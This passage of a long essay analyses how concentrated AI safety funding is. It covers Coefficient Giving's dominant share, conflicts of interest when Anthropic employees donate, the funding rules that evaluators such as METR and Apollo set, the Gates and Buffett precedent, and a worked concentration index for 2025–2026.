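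That calculation only illustrates how the figure could arise, because Coefficient Giving's appeal doesn't show how it was calculated. Coefficient Giving also has a reason to make outside giving sound attractive, because it hopes to advise the donors. The forum post used a different method and reached a similar but somewhat lower estimate. Its guess was that organisations Good Ventures wouldn't fund could reach only about 25% of the available philanthropic money, and that in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high.

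New donors can find grants better than Good Ventures' marginal grant because Good Ventures is the field's main donor, so one couple's time, reputation and citizenship limit what the whole field can do. If the field had twenty big donors of different nationalities and politics, one of them would probably have funded the good conservative think tank already, and the best remaining grants would be only about as good as anyone's marginal grant. New donors' advantage should therefore shrink as they fund the best of these grants. It could grow for a while first, though, if Good Ventures has to accept weaker projects as its AI giving expands, because the grants it still refuses would look better by comparison.

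When a main donor leaves, new donors may replace only part of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported in *Has your organisation lost funding* that Good Ventures, whose grants had supported much of its research for 18 months, had stopped funding work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates. The Navigation Fund promised to sustain the insect work through 2026. Other animal projects had no secure funding, and the research on digital sentience had raised some money but no long-term commitments.

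Coefficient Giving's appeal and Lewars's argument address somewhat different problems. The appeal concerns work that one donor refuses to fund, which a second donor could support while still taking Coefficient Giving's advice. Lewars is concerned with a grantmaker's blind spots, which require a second grantmaker. Lewars says GiveWell is no counterweight to Coefficient Giving in global health because so much of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, and *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* puts that gift at roughly the total GiveWell expected to grant this year. In AI safety, twenty new donors who all follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations would fix the first problem but leave the second much as it is. Coefficient Giving does say it welcomes independent advisers such as Longview.

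### Buffett's money and the Gates Foundation

The best-known case of a donor choosing an existing funder over a new one is Warren Buffett's. In 2006 he pledged 85% of his Berkshire Hathaway shares to five foundations, a gift then worth $37 billion, with five-sixths of it going to the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation (Loomis 2006, *Warren Buffett gives away his fortune*). He told Loomis, in *A conversation with Warren Buffett* (2006), that the Gates Foundation was "already scaled-up", while his family's own foundation had five employees. He thought the Gateses would choose better than he could, and he hoped other rich people would also give their money to skilled givers. An Anthropic employee could give much the same reasons today for donating through Coefficient Giving.

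Lewars calls Buffett's gifts to the Gates Foundation a cautionary tale. He argues that if Buffett had built a second foundation of similar size, global health would have had more independent judgement and more protection from scandal, and Gates could still have paid for the existing foundation's work from his own fortune. The last claim is hard to accept, because Buffett's first yearly gift, about $1.5 billion, was enough to roughly double the foundation's giving, and Gates would have had to spend his own money much faster to match it. A new foundation would also have taken years to build, and even the Gates Foundation had two years to adjust to the gift.

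Buffett gave the Gates Foundation about $48 billion over two decades. In July 2026 he left it out of his yearly gifts for the first time, after disclosures about Gates's meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to *Warren Buffett called Bill Gates' Epstein ties 'distasteful'* (Lake, 2026), he had held off while waiting for an outside review, but he also said that his children were ready to distribute his wealth. In Fox Business' *Warren Buffett excludes Gates Foundation from his annual donations of Berkshire stock*, he says he found nothing in Gates's conduct that he couldn't picture himself doing. Lewars doesn't claim that worries about concentration drove the decision.

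In November Buffett confirmed that all his remaining Berkshire shares, worth more than $160 billion, will go to four family foundations (Lake 2026, *Warren Buffett is giving $5.4 billion to his family foundations for Thanksgiving*). He has therefore ended up spreading his fortune among several grantmakers, which Lewars would have liked him to do twenty years earlier. The Gates Foundation can carry on without his money because it has a large endowment. A grantmaker that mostly passes on its donors' money, as Coefficient Giving does, would be in more trouble if its main donor left for reasons unrelated to its work.

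### The malaria complaint

Late in 2007 Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, sent his director general a memo about the Gates Foundation. Spending on malaria research had been as low as $84 million a year in the late 1990s, and the foundation had put in about $1.2 billion since 2000. Kochi called its money crucial, but he complained that many leading malaria scientists were now in a "cartel", with their funding linked to one another's, so that "each has a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others". *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil 2008) reported that independent reviews of research proposals were becoming hard to get.

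Kochi's example was giving babies an old malaria drug along with their vaccinations. Early studies found that this cut malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected for only a month, the drug could in rare cases cause deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. Kochi wrote that when WHO scientists raised doubts, the foundation and the researchers it funded responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

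Tadataka Yamada, the foundation's head of global health, answered that it encouraged plenty of outside review, and the WHO said the memo was one department's view. Kochi was defending his own agency's authority, and it isn't clear that bad science won, since the WHO itself recommended the treatment for parts of Africa in 2010. One outside expert who agreed with the memo said scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief, not the foundation. That suggests the risk may lie in one powerful official, which a large funder could partly fix by giving grantees someone else to appeal to.

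The foundation's influence on the field's goals is easier to see. In 2007 Melinda Gates said that "any goal short of eradicating malaria is accepting malaria". Global health experts had been cautious about that goal, but eradication came to shape every part of malaria work, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria*. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes a shift in research priorities towards a vaccine that stops mosquitoes from spreading the disease but doesn't protect the person who receives it. According to a 2008 news report republished by IDDO, an infectious disease data organisation, Kochi thought the talk of eradication was counterproductive. The goal may have been a good one, but a funder of that size could redirect a whole field without first persuading its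 experts, which is close to what Lewars fears in AI safety.

Kochi's complaint also bears on Lewars's own proposal. The malaria scientists belonged to different institutions, but their common funding made them reluctant to criticise one another. If fifteen AI safety funders support the same few hundred researchers and share their assessments before each large grant, one bad opinion could still lead all fifteen to turn a researcher down.

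## The case that new donors will change little

If those fifteen funders already thought alike, they could make similar grants without consulting one another. Much of the new private money will come from people who work at a few AI companies, read the same research, know one another and ask the same advisers where to give. Some critics therefore expect many more donors to add little independent judgement.

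### How separate choices converge

One of these critics described the mechanism in March 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Effective altruists came to rank AI safety among the most important causes, so some of them went to work at AI companies. Anthropic's enormous rise in value then made its staff rich. Staff who ask the movement's advisers where to donate will send much of their money to nonprofits the movement already favours, including some that exist to check on Anthropic. Nobody designed this loop, and donors decide for themselves, but they share a workplace, friends, advisers and a financial interest in one company, so their decisions tend to be similar.

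An Anthropic employee can easily see the point of tests that feed into the company's safety policy, or of research that makes its models behave better. PauseAI, which wants companies to stop building ever more powerful AI, is in effect asking that employee to pay for a campaign against their job. It would get less money even if nobody decided to exclude it. Another forum user added that this selection begins at hiring, because the people who apply are those who believe in Anthropic's approach.

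There is some evidence that the donors and the grantmakers belong to the same social network. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a similar move after almost seven years at the grantmaker. The press covering these donors also has ties to the grantmakers, as Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

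But thirty people are a tiny part of a company with more than 5,000 employees (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), and most future donors there may have no tie to the movement. Nolan also reports, however, that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, and early employees usually own the most stock. Most of the money could therefore still come from people with similar views, even if the donors are a mixed group.

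Berger doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to dominate. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion in Asterisk magazine, he said he expects deference from new donors to be "well under 50 percent". About half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which will make its own choices. But he was talking about philanthropy in general, and deference could be a good deal higher in AI safety, where few other advisers have any experience.

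### Predictions that could prove the critic wrong

The March post made three predictions for the next five years. Money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of all funding for AI safety nonprofits. Funding for groups that have called for binding limits on AI developers will grow more slowly than funding for the field as a whole. METR's budget will grow more slowly than the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds a lot of government or other non-industry money. The critic would admit being wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than half of the funding and the field's findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

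These predictions are useful to have on record, but they are imperfect tests. The 40% prediction concerns where money comes from, so it could come true even if a thousand employees each funded something different. Judging it also requires deciding which donors count as industry. Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki estimates his stake at between 0.8% and 2.5% of the company and says he moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025, but these figures need confirmation from a stronger source.

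The METR prediction has a different flaw. METR refuses gifts from AI company employees, so it wouldn't receive this money even if they all admired its work. The prediction about groups that want binding limits comes closest to testing the mechanism, although one large gift can double a small campaign group's budget and make growth look stronger than it is.

The critic admits that several things could weaken the loop. Government money for AI safety is growing, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund the field. Grantmakers may also have safeguards that the critic didn't know about. Open Philanthropy, for example, had a written conflict of interest policy that covered disclosure and how staff handle conflicts when they investigate and recommend grants. Such rules can keep a grantmaker from judging a friend's proposal, but they can't do much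 about a shared outlook.

METR is probably the best counterexample. The supporters named on its *About* page include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Coefficient Giving isn't among them. So an AI safety group can raise a lot of money from funders who don't all know each other, at least if it is as well known as METR.

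### The same people, cities and ideas

Another forum writer argued in May 2026 that donors in a hurry give to organisations with established reputations, which in AI governance are in a handful of cities. People in Lagos, Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo are drafting governance frameworks and running training programmes without salaries. Funders pass them over because nobody the funders already trust can vouch for them. The writer wants grantmakers to judge applicants by their work instead of their credentials, and to send scouts to places where they have no contacts.

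The post includes no count of the good projects that funders have missed, so it's hard to say how much the field loses this way. But one would expect the behaviour it describes where skilled grantmakers are scarce, because someone with too many applications to read will rely on a trusted colleague's recommendation.

In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) recalls that the rush of FTX money lowered standards and damaged the community's norms, and sees signs of the same thing now. One sign is daily pressure to move to San Francisco, on the promise that living there would multiply one's influence over the future by 10 to 1,000. The writer calls this an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence.

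Donors' ideas can spread along with their money. One forum commenter worries about what he calls the Anthropic model of AI safety. He describes it as the belief that researchers can solve alignment within a few years with enough money and talent, that building stronger models helps them, and that technical research reduces the danger more than regulation, treaties or public campaigns do. If Anthropic's staff fund most of the field and these beliefs are mistaken, most of the field will be working on the wrong things.

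ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as testing current models for dangerous abilities, and that outside researchers may find it easier to dissent from "lab orthodoxy". Transformer reports that Karnofsky has argued for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down. He may well be right that companies will adopt such measures sooner than ones that slow them down. But a donor who agrees with him has little reason to fund people who see slowing down as the goal.

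Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving won't fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving might simply think the group is ineffective. Either way, her complaint is about the existing lead funder, so concerns about Anthropic's influence can also arise in a field with one main grantmaker.

### Donors with shares in the company under examination

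Suppose an employee owns $10 million of her company's stock and gives $100,000 to a nonprofit that investigates the company. If its report lowers the share price by 1%, she loses another $100,000. Hardly anyone would do this calculation, but it is easier to give to a group that can't reduce the value of the donor's stock.

Promising the shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict. After Carlsmith announced his move, commenters asked why he would accept Anthropic stock. He agreed that the conflict was real but planned to take the stock for the time being. Another Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their own shares, pointed out that colleagues hold far more stock and would give to much the same causes, so a donor like that also has unselfish reasons to want the company to do well. The employee also thought that friends, colleagues and living in Berkeley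 or San Francisco distort judgement far more than shares do. If so, the critics are right about the shared environment, and selling the shares would fix only the smaller problem.

Grantees can have a conflict of interest before they receive any money. One forum user suggested that people who expect their allies at Anthropic to give away billions might go easy on Anthropic and be extra hard on OpenAI. *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post, warns that every nonprofit may start pitching Anthropic staff directly and that some will be less than honest to raise more. Until now, grantees in this community have been unusually frank with their funders.

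Some nonprofits may end up owning Anthropic shares. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its stock to charity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It has also announced a public benefit fund that commits shares to charities, according to Shultz (2026), *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. A safety group that kept such a gift as stock would have a direct stake in the success of a company it may need to criticise.

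In September 2026, TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* described outside scrutiny of AI companies as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. These valuations can change quickly. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November, and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Any pledge of a fixed number of shares lost the same proportion of its value. Donors' funds stop depending on these valuations once they sell their shares and hold something else, so TNW's description fits the next few years better than the long run.

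Donors' ties to Anthropic can also make safety groups look less independent. The Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) alleges that allies of Anthropic back the organisations warning about AI's harms. A headline like that could lose a group a politician's trust even if its work is scrupulous. Refusing money from Anthropic itself wouldn't help much, because the accusation is about its allies.

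### Which groups refuse the money

METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI company employees. An earlier appeal for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* said that METR would accept gifts from individual employees, apart from senior decision-makers, if these stayed below half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it turned away donations from executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was much stricter. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

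METR still uses a significant amount of AI companies' computing services for free, and it still accepts grants from pooled funds such as Longview's. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund and the fund's manager then chooses to support METR, the employee hasn't directed the gift, at least on a literal reading of the rule.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses money from the companies and personal gifts from their employees. The AI Now Institute, which studies the tech industry critically, has turned down corporate donors since mid-2022, according to a statement quoted in Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute*.

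Others limit the money or attach conditions to it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that AI developers, and charities acting for them, may supply at most 10% of its yearly revenue. It also keeps the right to publish what it learns and has turned down contracts that would have restricted this. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, takes the opposite view from METR on payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate, as an auditor would. Apollo refuses other grants and investments from them, won't let its fee depend on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

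Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and its *Support us* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Partnership on AI also accepts company money, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and others helped fund the nonprofit from the beginning, and it takes their core funding only as unrestricted gifts, to limit their influence over its agenda.

Few of these rules mention employees' own gifts, which will make up much of the new money. Transformer found no published policy on such gifts at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit. AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies, has a policy of accepting gifts from current and former employees who aren't executives. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies a majority of its funding.

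A strict funding rule protects the group that adopts it but can shift work to less careful groups. METR gives up the fastest-growing source of money, while a less careful evaluator can take it, hire more people and do more of the evaluations. Only a rule that all evaluators followed would prevent this. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky, who led the revision, has noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. An industry-wide rule would have to settle whether such a donation creates a financial interest.

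### Why it might not be so bad

Company employees don't all agree with their employers or with each other. Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, said in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that AVERI's donors inside the companies "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety.

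Political giving is harder to interpret. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff gave against their boss's side and in line with the company's main competitor. So employees don't simply follow their company, but staff at two rival firms backed the same politics, much as the March post predicted.

Rivalry could also help because someone whose fortune is in OpenAI has no financial reason to protect Anthropic, and vice versa, so each company's wealth could pay for scrutiny of the other. This works better for criticism of one company than for rules that would cost the whole industry money.

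Gifts are also hard to take back. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, donations from honestly earned shares would not be clawed back the way donations were after FTX. A group that already has the money can publish what it likes. Donors can still decline to give again, so five years' funding up front gives a critic more freedom than five yearly grants.

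A nonprofit can sell donated stock the day it arrives, and Anthropic's listing will make it easier for employees to sell their shares, but they may not want to. Before the listing, Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, because many thought the company would be worth far more.

An adviser between donor and grantee can steer an Anthropic employee away from groups that evaluate Anthropic, or pool many people's gifts so that no grantee depends on any one donor. Steering leaves the evaluators short of money, so pooling looks better. But pooling leaves more decisions to whoever runs the pool, and advisers have their own reasons to keep rich clients happy. Smith calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives". According to TNW, Berger answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

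### The democratic objection

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, would still have an objection if a hundred rich people with different employers, friends and opinions funded AI safety and none of them owned shares in AI companies. In the July discussion with Berger, he described big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He considers this a kind of power, which people in a democracy should examine before they thank anyone for it. A hundred donors would spread that power more widely than one, but they would still be unelected.

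Taxpayers also pay for part of these donations. In the United States, donors can give away shares that have risen in value without paying capital gains tax, and the charitable deduction is worth more to people in higher tax brackets. Berger agreed that these rules favour the rich. Reich asked why anyone should get tax subsidies and face so little accountability just for acting on a private view of what is good. His example was Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in America. Reich said he also had ideas about education while exercising, but not the money to act on them.

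Berger sees a billionaire's gift as a larger version of an ordinary person's donation, and he thinks that requiring public justification for everything leaves people too little freedom. He also argued that elections ignore many of the people philanthropy helps. The people who need a malaria vaccine can't vote in the United States. Similarly, most of the people an American AI company might put at risk live in other countries. Reich conceded that his theory, built for a single democratic state, doesn't easily apply to global problems.

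They disagree about whether a large gift is more like speech or more like government, and in AI safety the answer probably varies from grant to grant. Paying a mathematician to study neural networks takes nothing away from voters, but funding a campaign to change the law is closer to what worries Reich, who said the danger grows as philanthropists try to shape public policy. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* calls the growth in "undemocratic political spending" unsettling, but acknowledges that opponents of AI safety are also spending more and that the growth may or may not do good.

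Reich wants donors to pay for long experiments and then ask legislatures to take over the ones that work. Independent testing of AI models could follow that path, and Berger also talks about philanthropy paying for such work until regulators are ready. The two men therefore agree more in practice than in theory. Reich even advised the newly rich to give through organisations like Coefficient Giving. In his experience, Silicon Valley donors want to be effective, spend their money while they are alive and avoid hiring a huge staff, and they can rarely do all three without relying on someone else's staff.

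## How concentrated the funding is now

Coefficient Giving will probably allocate a little over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026, down from nearly three-quarters in 2025. Yet its dollar lead over the next-largest grantmaker has more than doubled. Both estimates use figures from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from Manifund, a website where donors fund publicly posted projects.

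### Who gives and who decides

The 1 November 2026 edition compares thirteen grantmakers. It leaves out most public money, including spending by government AI institutes. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A small team under Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI |
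| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Mostly its donors, on its staff's advice |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own staff |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Its own staff, mainly through a pooled fund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Part-time recommenders, subject to the donors' agreement |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its donors, on the advice of part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Its founder, JueYan Zhang, with almost no other staff |
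| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Its science staff |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Its own staff |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | A team of four |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Individual donors and regrantors |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1 | 4 | One full-time manager with two part-time advisers |

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, went from giving nothing to being the second-largest funder in a year. It has publicly named only three people on the team that makes these grants. That is more than $80 million per person, compared with about $13 million for each member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff. Outsiders cannot apply for the grants. The foundation calls the programme "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

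The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads its decisions across more people than any other funder in the table. Twelve recommenders worked on its main 2026 round, and about 40 other people each hold a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. But the company that runs the process declined to forward some of the grants the recommenders had backed. In October the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the researcher's public statements, and its donors didn't pay the rest of the grant.

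Lightcone Commons, which uses a similar process, started in July 2026. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, has criticized Open Philanthropy, but Moskovitz was one of the first donors to sign up.

### Working out the concentration index

*Announcing Trace*, which introduced Manifund's database of grants in August 2026, reported over 700 AI safety funders, but most of them are tiny. The concentration index accounts for their size by squaring each funder's share of the money and adding up the squares. A field with a single funder scores 1, and a field with ten equal funders scores 0.1.

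The 2025 column totals $566 million. Coefficient Giving's share is 409/566, or 72%, which squares to 0.522. Longview's 11% squares to 0.011, and the squared shares of the other six funders with a 2025 figure total 0.008. The index is the sum of these squares, 0.54.

The 2026 column adds up to $1,852 million. Squaring each funder's share of that total gives 0.292 for Coefficient Giving (54%), 0.018 for the OpenAI Foundation (13.5%), 0.012 for Longview (10.8%) and 0.008 for the other ten combined. The sum, 0.33, is the concentration index.

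One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score, which rises from 1.8 to 3. The field is still very concentrated by ordinary standards, since the US government's 2023 merger guidelines call any market with an index above 0.18 highly concentrated.

Coefficient Giving gave $349 million more than Longview in 2025 and should give $750 million more than the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. These are the second-largest funders in each year, and the ratio of Coefficient Giving's funding to theirs should fall from almost seven to four. Lewars's claim that it gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder now holds for all but two of the other twelve.

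The number that matters depends on what a grantee needs. An applicant that Coefficient Giving has turned down has far better prospects than a year ago, because the other grantmakers' total has risen from $157 million to $852 million. A group that wants a grant like Resolution's $160 million is hardly better off. Such a grant would use up most of Longview's giving for the year, and it is more than any of the ten smaller grantmakers expects to give in total.

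### How far to trust these numbers

The 2026 column is mostly forecasts, and some are rough. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, and the bulletin's $250 million figure is a guess based on that and the Foundation's wider plans. The Foundation had not published a list of these grants by 1 November. Without the $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62% and the index 0.42, so about two-fifths of the fall in the index depends on a funder whose safety grants outsiders cannot yet examine.

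Longview's figure has already changed a lot. Its published running total grew from $89 million to $266 million in about half a year, according to the summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The *Bulletin* doubled that increase to estimate roughly $350 million for the whole of 2026. The November figure of $200 million is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. If the $350 million estimate is right, the index is 0.30 and Coefficient Giving's lead over the second funder is $650 million.

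Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 is $351 million, which covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Adding two of its public funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for catastrophic risks more generally ($85 million), gives $409 million, but some of that probably paid for work unrelated to AI. The $351 million is more than the AI fund's total, even though that fund also includes policy work, probably because the public database is missing grants. It has no entry for the Resolution grant or the latest one to Redwood. The database also changes retroactively, and its total for the general fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in the second half of September.

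The $351 million is probably the better match for the 2026 forecast, because Coefficient Giving reports it in the same series as the "over $1 billion" it expects to commit this year. Using it lowers the 2025 share to 69% and the index to 0.50. Astralis has no 2025 figure, but it gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $20 million of that fell in 2025, the index for that year would drop from 0.54 to 0.51.

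Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, but some of that money will reach grantees over several years. The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI make up nearly 30% of the $1 billion expected for the year. Coefficient Giving's lead would be smaller if measured by what grantees can spend in 2026.

Some money is counted twice, but the amounts are small. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund supplied $2.8 million of the roughly $7 million that passed through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. None of these corrections alone brings the 2026 index up to the 2025 level, so the fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

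### How much of the money is new

Giving by the thirteen grantmakers should rise by about $1.29 billion between 2025 and 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 46% of the increase. The OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and the GTR AI Safety Fund, the clearest newcomers, account for at most 28%. Most of the rest comes from older organisations that are growing, such as Longview and Macroscopic. In the summer, the bulletin's compiler remarked that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and this is still mostly true.

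Some of the newer grantmaking also uses the same donors' money. Moskovitz is giving $29.0 million and Tallinn $34.1 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63.1 million main round, the first in which Tallinn has had a partner. The tentative plan for Lightcone Commons was for Moskovitz to give about $5 million to its first round and for Tallinn to give $10 million if others matched it.

Moskovitz and Tuna account for at most about 56% of the 2026 total, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's own 54%. The 56% assumes that all of Coefficient Giving's AI money came from them, but about a fifth of the money it directed across all causes in 2025 came from other donors, mostly for global health. Moskovitz is therefore letting more people decide how his money is spent without making the field much less dependent on him. This helps with the blind spots that worry Lewars but not with the risk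 that one donor leaves.

The people who judge AI safety grants are about as concentrated as the money. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving employs 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff who work on these grants, or 54%, the same as its share of the funding. That probably overstates its share of the people who choose grants, because the count includes some of its operations and communications staff and leaves out part-time evaluators at other funds.

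The smaller group is also closely connected. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and the programme's advisory board includes JueYan Zhang of the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated it and were recommending it to their donors. Their agreement is reassuring if they worked separately, but readers can't tell from the appeal whether they did.

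Many of these donors may also be exposed to the same market. Austin Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. Chen founded Manifund and knows many of the funders, but he gives no calculation. If he is right, up to 71% of the 2026 money, including the OpenAI Foundation's, comes from donors that a slump in AI shares would hurt. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's answer of 10% and would have guessed higher.

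Coefficient Giving has tried to keep financial interests out of its own decisions. It has begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it can fund work on AI policy without a financial stake. This rule doesn't cover what its donors own.

### What the other funders pay for

Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for the first AI companies to set up mutual inspections for dangers such as leaks from laboratories. His fund still reflects a distinct view, though it now directs about a sixteenth as much money as Coefficient Giving.

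Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, works on preventing the misuse of AI, on cooperation between advanced AI systems, and on AI welfare, which is part of the digital minds research that Good Ventures had declined to fund. It brings different interests, but it doesn't give applicants many more places to apply because it mostly finds its own grantees and doesn't answer most unsolicited proposals.

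The Astralis Foundation is British and has a Swedish sister organisation. Its money comes from more than a dozen donors in several countries, and it refuses gifts from the major AI companies and their employees. It funds AI safety work in Asia, including China, and AI governance work in Europe. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis and Macroscopic offer about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do. These countries could, for instance, use their place in the chip supply chain as leverage or act as neutral verifiers of agreements.

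In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years. His GTR AI Safety Fund backs people rather than set projects, anywhere in the world and at any career stage. Its subjects include AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour, as well as the more familiar danger of losing control of AI systems. Beckers isn't wholly new to the field, since his foundation has supported Apollo Research and an initiative for whistleblowers at AI companies since 2023.

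Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gives mainly to university researchers. Its first AI safety programme divided $10 million among 27 projects. Its wider AI portfolio leans towards speeding up AI and putting it to good use, so its outlook is quite different from Coefficient Giving's. But its safety funding is small and slow to arrive. The foundation closed three calls for AI safety proposals between May and August 2026 and had announced no winners by November.

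The large general-purpose American foundations have given even less to AI safety itself. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries. The two grants total less than twice Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant. Packard also belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition of US foundations that has pledged $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects democracy, education, jobs, culture and security. That subject is much wider than AI safety, and the bulletin's table leaves the coalition out.

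Macroscopic, Astralis, Tallinn's fund, Beckers and Schmidt Sciences together expect to give $294 million in 2026, or 16% of the total. Roughly that much of the year's funding comes from funders with a noticeably different outlook. The $294 million is a little more than half of what the whole field received in 2025.

### How much grantees depend on Coefficient Giving

Grantees' dependence on Coefficient Giving varies enormously. Resolution started with no other funder, while METR names Coefficient Giving nowhere among its supporters.

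BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, falls between these extremes. Its three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving is 36% of the $71 million it has raised in total, though later support makes the true share higher. FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal backers but does not break down the amount by funder. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, has said that most of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, which lists four grants to it totalling $4.4 million between November 2024 and February 2025.

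Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $50.1 million in donations since June 2022, of which $47.8 million, or about 96%, came from Coefficient Giving. That total excludes donations below $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant whose amount isn't given, and the fees that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for Epoch's work. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is therefore somewhat lower.

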